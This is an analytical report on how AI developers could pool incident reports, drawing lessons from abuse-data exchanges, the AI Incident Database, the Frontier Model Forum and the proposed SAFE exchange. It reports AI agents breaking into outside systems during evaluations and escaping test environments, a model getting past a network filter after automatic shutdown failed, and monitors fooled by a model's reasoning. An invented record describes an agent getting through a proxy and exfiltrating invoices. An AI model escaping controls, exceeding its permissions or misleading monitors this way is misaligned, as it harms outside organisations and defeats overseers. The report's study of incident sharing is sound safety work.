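CISA responded that it was working on recruitment and considering alternatives to AIS, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. A year later, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency still had no final plan for AIS after the expiry of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind the programme. It is unclear whether AIS has recovered since.

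### How much one service can learn from another

Even if every member contributes fully, a pool is useful only if one member's information helps another. *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas, Amira and colleagues, 2016) tested this with data from six Google services, including Gmail, YouTube and the system that screens new accounts. Over two weeks in April 2015, the services reported 45 million internet addresses for abuse such as spam and fake accounts. The researchers treated the services as members of an exchange and calculated, for each pair, what share of the abuse against one service came from addresses the other had reported within the same 24 hours.

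On average, a service could have caught 14% of its abuse by using other services' reports. Only 6% of the addresses attacked more than one service in a day, but some of these were very active. Other services' reports covered at most 13% of Gmail's spam, compared with 43% of fake accounts.

Acting on the reports was harder. The 43% came from addresses that had also failed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, but people fail these tests too. When the researchers counted only addresses that failed at least 90% of their attempts, the figure dropped to 10%. Most abusive addresses (62%) also carried legitimate traffic, often because several people shared one connection. Blocking every address on another service's list could have turned away 6% to 16% of legitimate new users. The researchers suggest that each service use the reports as one signal among several in its own detection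 system.

The information also went out of date quickly. About two-thirds of the addresses were abusive on only one day of the fortnight. Internet providers reassign addresses, so a warning that arrives a week late may lead a service to block an innocent customer.

The main limitation is that the study uses one company's data to represent a whole exchange. Thomas and colleagues chose Google's data because the real exchanges were new and open only by invitation. Google's services don't compete with each other and had no reason to withhold anything, so the study estimates how useful the information is once everyone has shared it. It does not test whether rivals would share it.

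### A volunteer pool and its filter

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, formed during the pandemic, was a much more open exchange. It attracted over 4,000 members, who submitted suspicious web domains for a free public blocklist. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the coalition, the largest volunteer community of its kind, and found that existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of the domains when the coalition listed them.

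The coalition did better on its original subject, COVID-19. Existing systems covered only 25.1% of the COVID-related domains on its blocklist, but these domains made up less than 4% of the list. Most of the rest was ordinary abuse such as phishing, which other organisations already had ways of dealing with.

The coalition's quality check helps explain this. The coalition ran submissions through VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security products, and set a high threshold for listing. This kept false alarms low, but a domain that nobody else had noticed was likely to fail the check. Only about 5% of user-submitted indicators reached the blocklist, and most of its contents came from existing industry sources.

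The custodian of an AI incident database could make the same mistake. If it released only reports that a second developer had confirmed, it would withhold reports of a new kind of failure until at least two developers had experienced it. It could instead release unconfirmed reports labeled as such, but members would then have to identify the false alarms themselves.

Bouwman and colleagues measured whether the information was new, but not how many attacks it prevented. Their subjects were also volunteers in an emergency, and most had no customers to lose by helping.

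Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) studied one kind of direct channel in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, and remarked that little work had quantified the benefits of sharing incident data. No study, even from 2024 to 2026, seems to have compared small trusted groups with large exchanges on how much of the information members use. The common belief that small groups share better information may well be true, but it rests mostly on experience and on models like those of Currarini and Feri.

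### Concentration, overlap and delay

These studies suggest three quantities that the custodian of an AI incident database could track. The first is concentration, meaning how much the pool depends on its largest contributors. A simple test is to remove the largest contributor's reports and count the rest. In the earlier example with six developers, developer A files 10 of the 28 reports, so the pool would lose 36% of its reports if A left.

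A custodian can also calculate an effective number of contributors,

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where s₁ is the first member's share of the reports, and so on. If all six developers filed equally, the answer would be 6. With the shares in the example, it is about 3.6. In the COVID-19 coalition, ten users made 90% of the contributions, so the effective number was at most about 12 in a community of thousands.

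Some concentration of reports is unavoidable in AI. A developer that runs far more agents than its rivals will probably have more incidents to report, and a high share may only mean that it reports honestly. The measure is most useful as a warning of how much the pool would lose if one company stopped sharing. A custodian should count only reports that other members could use, since a large contributor might file hundreds of trivial ones.

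Overlap is the most relevant of the three to bilateral channels. Suppose developers send 40 incidents directly to each other and file 60 with the pool, and 30 incidents appear in both. Then 75% of the incidents shared directly also reached the pool. Only 50% of the pool's incidents were also shared directly, so a developer who had seen every direct message would still learn of 30 more incidents by reading the pool.

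If the 75% fell over time, that could be a sign of displacement. It could also mean that the developers had begun to tell each other about minor incidents that they would never have reported to the pool. To tell these apart, the custodian would need to know whether the pool was losing serious incidents. (Overlap can also help to estimate how many incidents nobody reported.)

Calculating any of these measures requires access to both channels. Moore and Clayton could find the gaps between company A's list and company B's only because each company trusted them with its data. AI developers might let an auditor compare their private messages with the shared database and publish only the totals. Matching AI incidents would be harder than matching phishing sites, because a computer can compare web addresses, but two reports of the same AI incident may give different names and dates.

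Delay is the time between somebody detecting an incident and another organisation using the report. A custodian would need to record when the developer noticed the incident, when the pool received and released the report, and when a reader changed something as a result. It should record the date of the incident separately, because otherwise a developer that took five months to notice a failure and reported it the next day would appear to have been fast.

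An average delay doesn't show whether a few cases were very slow. Phishing sites that company A never found had a mean lifetime of 112 hours but a median of 20. Most of the harm therefore came from a minority that stayed up for many days. A custodian should publish the median and the share of reports that took longer than, say, a month.

Even if a shared incident database is too slow to warn the owner of a system that an agent has just entered, it may still be fast enough to help other developers, who can use the lessons months later.

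### Why addresses are easier to pool than explanations

A malicious address takes up one line, and every security system reads it the same way. A recipient can search its own logs for the address without knowing how the sender found it. Checking a submission can also take little effort. PhishTank, a public database of phishing sites, asks volunteers to vote on whether each submission is genuine. Virus Bulletin's *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (2008) found that the volunteers had rejected only 3% of 176,654 verified submissions, though inexperienced users made far more mistakes than experienced ones.

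An explanation of why a model misbehaved has none of these advantages. The reader needs to know what task the model had, which tools it could use, what instructions it received and what it did at each step. Much of this may be confidential. A volunteer can't check the explanation by opening a web page, and even the developer may be unable to reproduce the behavior.

Some detail disappears even when firms share simple indicators. Thomas and colleagues point out that an email service works with messages, while a social network works with accounts, so an exchange must reduce both to a shared feature, such as an address. That can remove the evidence that a group of accounts was working together. Members also disagree about what counts as abuse. Five new accounts from one address in a short time may look suspicious to one network and normal to another. An AI incident report reduced to a few standard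 fields would lose much of what readers need, as with reports in the hospitals' Common Formats.

Putting an address on a blocklist also embarrasses the attacker rather than the reporter. The address will probably be useless within days, whereas an account of an escaped agent may remain useful to competitors and lawyers for years.

AI incidents do produce some indicators. If an agent uploads a harmful software package, for example, its developer could immediately circulate the package's name and fingerprint so that anyone who had installed it could remove it. The developer could send the full explanation to the pool later. But the take-down companies' lists were very easy to share, and the companies still withheld them from rivals. A standard form for AI incidents would make reporting easier, but it would not remove the commercial motive to withhold information from rivals.

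## Data quality and confidentiality in AI incident records

The best-known collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw mainly on public reports, especially news stories. They can therefore grow even if developers are reluctant to cooperate, but they miss incidents that journalists don't hear about.

### What the public collections contain

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) described the original design of the AI Incident Database. Each incident has a number, which all reports about it share. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, had 18 reports at that point. A public leaderboard credited the people who submitted the most. McGregor left the incidents without titles, partly because he expected the companies and non-profits behind the project to disagree about the wording.

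Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, searched for AI incident collections and chose two open ones for close study, the AI Incident Database (657 incidents in May 2024) and AIAAIC (905). They read each collection's rules, submitted an incident to each to see how the process worked, and downloaded the public data.

Four named individuals had submitted 320 of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents (49%), and anonymous submitters had added another 96. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that the top submitters are or were editors of the database, so much of the concentration comes from editors whose job is to find and enter news stories. The reading habits of a few people still affect which incidents are recorded. The Guardian supplied more reports than any other outlet, and Agarwal and Nene found little about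 telecoms or electricity supply in either collection.

The two collections shared only six data fields: an incident number, a headline, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer (the organisation using the system). An engineer who wanted to know which safeguard failed, or what fixed it, would have to rely on a journalist having asked about it.

The database's editors have tried to get this information from the companies. In 2023 they began to tag official responses from developers and deployers, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. They contrast this with the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Unlike most AI incidents, that crash was investigated by officials who published detailed reports, and a researcher used these and other public accounts to identify 24 separate sources of risk.

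The OECD's monitor relies on automation to keep up with the news. Its entry *AI Cybersecurity Models Raise Global Security Concerns* (2026) has an AI-generated summary of the release of two powerful models, a note on whether the event counts as an incident or a hazard, and a warning that the contents are not the OECD's official view. Automation can process more articles than a few editors, but it can't recover facts that no article contains. Even the AI Incident Database entry on the agent break-ins of 2026 consists of press reports.

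### Eight years on a tight budget

McGregor started work on the database in 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a body that technology companies fund and govern jointly with non-profits. The Partnership on AI's *Workstream* page dates the public introduction to November 2020. McGregor and others later founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to run the database. A research institute of UL, the product-safety organisation, joined as a partner in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024).

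The AIID has been short of money throughout. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, writes that the database held over 5,000 reports and reached more than 400,000 users in 2025. That November its servers sent out enough data for nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole collection, and hosting costs jumped the following month. He thinks philanthropic grants are poorly suited to maintenance, so he is looking for sponsors among firms that sell governance and compliance services. Sponsors would get early access to the data and a say in how the database develops.

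A compliance firm has few failures of its own to report, unlike the banks that pay for their loss exchange. The database's survival shows that a small group can maintain a public collection for years on little money, but not that it can persuade developers to contribute.

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own incident collections. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this has not happened as he hoped, and mainly blames the law for companies' reluctance. A court may order a company to hand over an honest account of harm, which would be especially useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits waiting. Companies do keep complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without the word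 "harm". McGregor suggests that their lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements. That might protect the company and improve its product, but other developers would not see what prompted the requirement.

### What developers find in their own logs

Developers' logs contain the technical detail that news stories lack, but incidents are hard to find in them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

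Anthropic initially missed a fourth incident, which dated from January. It later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to conduct the search, and that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In the January incident, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outsider's system, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

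Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is only partly reassuring. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The four may also have been easier to find than an unknown incident, because the staff who designed the search already knew about them. AI reviewers can miss incidents too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of the four, because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this as true.

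The four incidents are also a tiny part of what developers are examining. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that evaluators would consider problematic. The figure, which comes from unnamed sources, includes failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm.

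Mills's sources explained that even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes when a company does hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on tests it could complete only by escaping. At that rate, 20,000 episodes would take about 1.3 million runs, though the 20,000 total probably covers many other kinds of behaviour, not just escapes.

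### Thresholds, triage and duplicates

The pool needs a threshold for full reports, because requiring one for every such episode would be unworkable. If a developer spent half an hour on each of 20,000 episodes, the reports would take 10,000 hours, about a year's work for five people.

Requiring reports only when an outsider is harmed would exclude near misses. Mills's sources say that models often get past safeguards with a technique that no human had thought of. If an agent discovered such a technique and then failed for an unrelated reason, its developer would have something very useful to tell the others. A better rule might require a full report when an agent affects an outsider, when a safeguard the developer relied on fails, or when the method is new, and only a quarterly count of all other incidents.

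Developers also have to decide what to look at first. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, referred to "petabytes of agent activity logs". In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said that it sets priorities by the type and severity of the impact on third parties. The company added that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that OpenAI was developing a framework.

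It makes sense to prioritise incidents by severity, but severity is hard to judge before anyone has read the log. Outsiders may not raise the alarm either. In July, neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. A developer could check its own sorting by reading a random sample of the low-priority cases. If it set aside 18,000 episodes, read 200 of them at random and found two serious ones, it could expect about 180 serious cases among the 18,000. An estimate based on two cases would be very rough, but it would be a good reason to read more of them.

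Duplicates are another difficulty, because the total depends on whether one counts incidents, runs or affected systems. Anthropic's four incidents came from seven runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company. In another case, 15 systems installed a malicious package that Claude had published.

The AI Incident Database groups incidents as "variants" when they involve the same system, causes and harms. This keeps the list readable, but editors often can't tell whether the causes match. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of crashes involving the same model of self-driving car. One car may brake for no reason while another misreads a stop sign, but the reports often lack the details needed to distinguish these causes. A developer has those details, so it could file one record per cause and state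 how many runs and outside systems were involved.

### A record that another developer could use

The following record describes an invented incident at an invented developer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Model K, checkpoint 14, with version 2.3 of the developer's agent software |
| Task | Repair failing tests in a billing program |
| Permissions | Intended: edit the program's files and download software packages through a proxy. Actual: the proxy also allowed uploads to outside sites |
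| What happened | The agent ran out of memory, opened an account with a free computing service and uploaded test files containing 212 real customer invoices |
| Failed controls | The proxy checked the first address in each request but not redirects. Staff had turned off the alert for large uploads in test environments |
| Detection | An engineer noticed the upload during a weekly review of proxy logs |
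| Dates | Event: 3 March, 02:10 to 02:55. Detection: 9 March. Notice to the computing service: 9 March. Report to the pool: 16 March |
| Preserved evidence | Full transcript, proxy log and a copy of the test environment |
| Fix | The proxy now checks redirects. The agent got out in 6 of 50 repeat runs with the old proxy and in none of 50 with the new one |
| Confidence | High for the agent's actions, since the transcript and proxy log agree. Low for its reasons. Unknown whether anyone else read the invoices |

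A reader at another company could check their company's proxy the same afternoon. Without the entries on permissions and failed controls, the reader would learn only that an agent had uploaded some invoices.

An incident record should give the exact model version because related models can behave very differently. When Anthropic recreated a test with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1. The record should also list intended and actual permissions separately. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had internet access it was not supposed to have.

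The time an incident ended also matters. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes an OpenAI training run on 20 September in which a model got around a network filter. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. A record that gave only the detection time would make the response look successful.

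Some incidents have no clear start or end. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials introduced the faulty components, and the harm to the families continued long after the accusations. The form should accept a range of dates for such cases.

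Incident records can only preserve evidence that exists. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use disabled both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. Until April 2026, the only way to find the affected conversations was to go back to the raw transcripts.

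The confidence field lets a developer report an incident before fully understanding it. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification scheme that separates known causes from likely or possible ones. A custodian could use the same labels and phone the developer about doubtful entries, as NASA's analysts do with pilots.

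### Estimating what nobody reported

Even perfect records give little indication of how many incidents are missing. If two lists cover the same kind of event, the overlap between them gives an estimate of that number.

Suppose developers report 40 incidents to a pool in a year, and companies whose systems agents entered compile their own list of 30. Twelve incidents appear on both. The companies therefore caught 12 of the developers' 40, or 30%. If they caught the same share of all incidents, their 30 reports are 30% of the total, so the total is

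40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, which leaves 42 that neither group reported. The overlap is so small that, from chance alone, the true total could easily be anywhere between about 65 and 130.

The bigger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. In practice, serious incidents are more likely to appear on both. Suppose the reports divide as follows.

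| | Developers' list | Companies' list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious | 16 | 14 | 8 | 28 |
| Minor | 24 | 16 | 4 | 96 |
| Sum | 40 | 30 | 12 | 124 |

Estimating each group separately gives a total of 124 incidents instead of 100, which raises the number unseen from 42 to 66. The simple estimate was too low because most of the overlap came from a few conspicuous incidents.

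If direct notices to affected companies displaced some shared reports, the error would go the other way, because fewer incidents would appear on both lists. If the overlap fell from 12 to 6, the formula would give 200, even if the true number hadn't changed. A custodian that didn't check the direct notices could mistake displacement for a large number of hidden incidents. Failing to match two reports of the same event also inflates the estimate.

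Anthropic's searches show how dependent lists can mislead. The July search found three incidents, and the wider search found four, including the same three. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that nothing remains undiscovered. But Anthropic conducted both searches and used AI to read the transcripts each time, so both could have missed the same incident for the same reason. Lists from affected companies would be more independent, though they may be short if the companies don't notice the intrusions. An incident that left no trace would not appear on either kind of list.

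### Anonymity among six members

In a pool of six companies, a member that knows it didn't file a report has five candidates for who did. Suppose the report mentions that the agent could control a web browser, and public product pages show that three of the five have no such agent, which leaves two candidates. If one of them runs four times as many of these agents as the other, and their failure rates are similar, the member can name the larger operator as the source with 80% confidence.

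Bilateral channels weaken confidentiality further by making it easier to identify who filed a report. If a reader has narrowed the source to two developers, and has an agreement to exchange all incidents with one of them, then an incident that developer never mentioned must have been reported by the other. This can happen without anyone breaking a promise or leaking anything, and a custodian can't detect it by counting reports.

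Outside sources can also reveal details that an incident record omits. Anthropic's later account refers only to an "evaluation partner", but its July post had already named the firm, Irregular, and SecurityWeek repeated the name. Anthropic may not have meant to hide the name, but a custodian that removed it from a record would not have kept it confidential.

The custodian can delay publication. By the time a report comes out, other members may have had similar incidents, making the source harder to identify, and the first account may have been corrected. But until then, everyone else keeps running the faulty set-up. Delay also does little to disguise a distinctive incident. A year later, readers would still recognise the malicious package that ran on 15 systems. It makes more sense to send out the fix immediately and delay the full report, as long as the fix doesn't reveal what happened.

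Aggregation hides more. The custodian might announce that members reported seven escapes through package proxies this quarter. Everyone would then know to check their proxies, but not what to look for. Aggregation also needs a minimum number of contributors. If only two developers reported those seven escapes, the one that filed three would know the other filed four. With a minimum of three contributors, a six-member pool would have to withhold many categories, including almost every new kind of failure.

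Tiered access keeps the detail in incident records but limits who sees it. AIAAIC, for instance, keeps contributors' details private and gives information about harms only to premium members. Anthropic released one lightly redacted transcript to the public and initially withheld the others to protect the affected organisations, while METR's investigators got much wider access. In a shared database, independent analysts could read the full records and write warnings for the members. But the engineers best placed to spot a similar fault in their own systems would then see only what the analysts chose to pass on.

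Cryptographic matching like that designed by Moran and Moore for lists of phishing sites could let two developers discover that their agents had entered the same company's systems without revealing anything else. A custodian could also use it to measure the overlap between private notices and the pool. But it works only on items that match exactly, such as internet addresses or package names, and developers would learn nothing about the failure from a match. Sharing a simple hash (a scrambled code) of each item would not be secure enough, because a rival could hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for a match.

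For six developers, tiered access combined with an immediate warning about the fix probably loses the least. This arrangement relies heavily on the analysts, who would know exactly whose agent had failed.

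## Exchanges built or proposed for AI developers

Six companies already run an exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, the same number as in the pool in the earlier examples. The Forum has had a mandate to set up trusted ways of sharing safety information since its launch in July 2023, and in March 2025 all of its members signed an agreement to start sharing. The Forum lists the companies in the pilot as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed a second exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Of the six companies in the Forum's pilot, only Amazon and Microsoft belong to the coalition.

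### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Under the agreement, members share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, and about threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. They also share information about "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, attack computer systems or act autonomously.

These categories describe subjects rather than events, so it isn't always clear whether an incident falls within them. Suppose an agent leaves its test machine through a badly configured proxy. Its developer could report the agent's skill in finding the route as a capability of concern, or treat the proxy as an ordinary fault in its own network, unrelated to the model. Sharing is voluntary, so the developer doesn't have to report either one.

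The Frontier Model Forum started with fairly safe material. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes early briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. The Forum notified researchers at the other companies. This shows that the Forum can reach the right people, but not that members will share failures they would rather not publish.

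A recipient may use the information in nine ways: to detect threats, develop models more safely, prepare for incidents, design evaluations, strengthen safeguards, do safety research, write internal safety policies, monitor for misuse, and find weaknesses in its own systems. These limits on use address a problem in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, where a firm has less reason to share information that lets a rival cut costs. But they would be hard to enforce. For example, a member may use what it learns to generate training data that closes known safety gaps. That data might also make its model a better product, and the company that supplied the information can't inspect its rival's training runs.

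Competitors that exchange information also risk breaking antitrust law, since they could discuss prices or release dates in the same meetings. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance and protect intellectual property, though it has publicly described them only in general terms.

None of the nine uses covers passing a report to a database outside the Forum. A developer can still report its own incident wherever it likes, but a member that learned of the incident through the Forum apparently couldn't forward the report, at least without permission. Hospital reports weren't shared further because patient safety organisations had little reason to pass them on, whereas here the rules may prevent members from doing so.

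### What the Forum says about its first year

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum called the first year's results promising and said the information had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

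The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed three public documents on the agreement as of June 2026. None of them shows how many items members shared, how many of the six contributed, or how quickly anyone acted on what they received.

The Forum argues that the exchange works because its scope is narrow. Covering only a few risks brings together the teams that deal with them, so they get information they can use and have a reason to keep taking part. The Forum believes a broad exchange overwhelms them with material that lacks context. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition's blocklist offers some support for this, since it contained much more new information on pandemic-related domains than on ordinary phishing. A narrow scope also limits what a leak could expose.

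The Forum's record is a weak test of the argument because members don't have to share anything. All six companies have stayed, but a member could read the jailbreaks others share for a year and contribute none. The airlines' pooled flight data had a similar gap between membership and contribution.

A narrow scope can also become outdated. The 2025 announcement focused mainly on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats, but many of the incidents of 2026 involved agents doing ordinary tasks in poorly isolated test environments. If it is unclear whether the agreement covers such cases, members may share information actively and still not hear about the failures that matter most to them.

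The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore sharing with governments. This would show whether the arrangement still works when participants know each other less well.

### What SAFE would require

The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and published the SAFE draft on 4 August. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it.

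Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out the main terms. Members would report an incident if an AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation, or breaches confidential information. They would also report certain near misses, and any system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would preserve the evidence, including prompts and the agent's tool calls, permissions and credentials.

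Members would have to report an incident whatever the agent's intent, even if the agent believed its environment was simulated. The draft acknowledges that such a belief "may explain an incident", and Anthropic had offered that explanation for its own incidents in July. The rule also seems to cover agents that an attacker has hijacked, which the American agencies' October definition leaves out.

Suppose a member detects an incident on Thursday 1 October 2026, and the deadlines run from that day. It tells the affected organisations as soon as possible. If it has credible evidence that customers' data was exposed, it tells those customers by 4 October, under a 72-hour limit that Cybersecurity Dive reports. Its confidential report reaches SAFE by 7 October, four business days after detection. It publishes a preliminary factual account by 31 October, where appropriate, and reports on its repairs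 by 30 December.

SAFE therefore combines bilateral notices with a shared database. The developer notifies the affected company first and reports to the database a few days later. Both reports can use much of the same evidence, so the second should take less work. The exchange would also inform affected parties itself, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). That could help when a developer overlooks a company whose systems its agent only passed through.

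The timetable has no step for warning a rival developer. A member that warned a competitor by telephone on 1 October would still have to report to SAFE by 7 October. This duty should stop private warnings from displacing reports, but only if SAFE could tell that a report was missing.

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six large developers in the pilot, with others to follow | Developers, companies that deploy AI, cloud and tool providers, researchers, infrastructure operators |
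| What members share | Model flaws, threats, capabilities of concern | Agent incidents, certain near misses, supporting evidence |
| Who holds it | The Forum runs the exchange | SAFE, under independent governance that is still to be set up |
| Duty or choice | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, but members would have to report |
| Permitted use | Nine safety and security uses | Analysis of recurring failures and recommended controls |
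| Deadlines | None announced | Four business days to SAFE; 30 days for a public account; 90 days for repairs |
| Protection | Confidentiality, with antitrust and property safeguards | Confidential first report, but no safe harbour |
| Publication | General progress reports and some guidance | Preliminary accounts where appropriate; tests, detection rules and other guidance |
| Funding | Member firms | No funder named at launch |

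### Who has joined and who is in charge

A September copy of the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed SAFE as a current request for comments, and no adopted version seems to have followed by October. The alliance has kept growing. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced on 19 October that the company had joined. GitLab wrote about open tools and documentation, not about reporting its incidents, so the number of alliance members may greatly exceed the number that would accept SAFE's duties.

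The alliance includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on 9 October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members. When Tech.eu asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, replied that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them.

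The Forum might explain these absences, since all four companies can already share information there. But Amazon and Microsoft also belong to the Forum, and they joined the alliance. The four could have other reasons to stay out, including the public account after 30 days, the lack of a safe harbour and Nvidia's part in founding the alliance. Opposition to open-source AI is less likely to explain all four absences, because OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance, according to TechCrunch reporting that Tech.eu cites. The membership lists are therefore consistent with the Forum keeping companies out of the alliance, but they are weak evidence for it.

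The alliance has tried to become less dependent on Nvidia. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, raised the problem of a consortium that takes most of its direction from one company, and reported on 2 September that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, had taken over the alliance. The foundation formally announced the move on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). The SAFE draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

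These are useful promises, but SAFE's independence will depend on who appoints the analysts and who pays them. The cost need not be high, since ten analysts at $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million, or $25,000 for each of 120 members. Equal fees would protect SAFE's independence better than fees based on size, because analysts might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed a company that paid a third of the budget.

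### Objections to SAFE

A reader of CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* pointed out that SAFE offers companies nothing like the penalty waiver that encourages pilots to report to NASA, and said lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies immunity after the summer's disclosures. He also observed that air traffic controllers can see a plane go off course without the pilot's help, while the public learned of the AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. He asked what SAFE could offer, and Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the article, answered that it would at least offer a common system of record.

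That doesn't really answer the question, because it leaves the free-riding problem unsolved. A stronger answer is that some incidents become public anyway, and a company that reported early might look better when they do. But this reason is weakest for incidents nobody outside the company has noticed.

Nvidia responds that companies want to share. Julien Soriano, its deputy security chief, told Axios there had been very little pushback, and the alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of exchanging threat information. But the phishing take-down companies kept their lists from rivals. Supporting a draft in August is also easy because no one has to file a report under it yet.

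Lawsuits are a related concern. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned newsletter from an AI company, argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the telemetry that SAFE asks members to preserve. This is plausible, but an American company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep the relevant records anyway. SAFE would add risk mostly through new documents, such as a candid account of which control failed and why. The alliance could reduce that risk by asking members for the facts first and leaving the analysis to its own staff, if some law protected the staff's work.

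Another Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder and said that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system. These are two different arrangements, since NASA's system collects voluntary accounts, while accident investigators examine flight recorders after a crash. In an AI incident, the developer owns the recorder and decides who sees the data. SAFE's draft duty to preserve evidence therefore matters a good deal, but preserving a log does not give anyone independent access to it.

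Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot, has a different objection. He thinks SAFE lacks a public institution to play NASA's role, and he worries that its lessons could stay within a network of companies close to the leading AI markets. He proposes keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public by default. Any exception would be narrow and temporary, and the company whose system failed would not decide on it alone. He also wants bodies such as the OECD to help define the categories before a pilot program sets them.

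The drafters expect SAFE to publish tests, detection rules and reference configurations where appropriate, but how much it publishes would depend on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The vetting Weatherford described could also exclude smaller or foreign developers, though he wanted it in order to keep untrustworthy organisations from reading about new ways to escape a test environment.

Tech.eu asked Weatherford whether the alliance was only symbolic. He conceded that some company would always ask whether sharing was in its own interest, and he pointed to the number of participants. That number is weak evidence that frontier developers will share reports, since members such as Visa and Uber don't train frontier models. These members could still be useful, because companies that use agents can report failures that the model's developer never sees.

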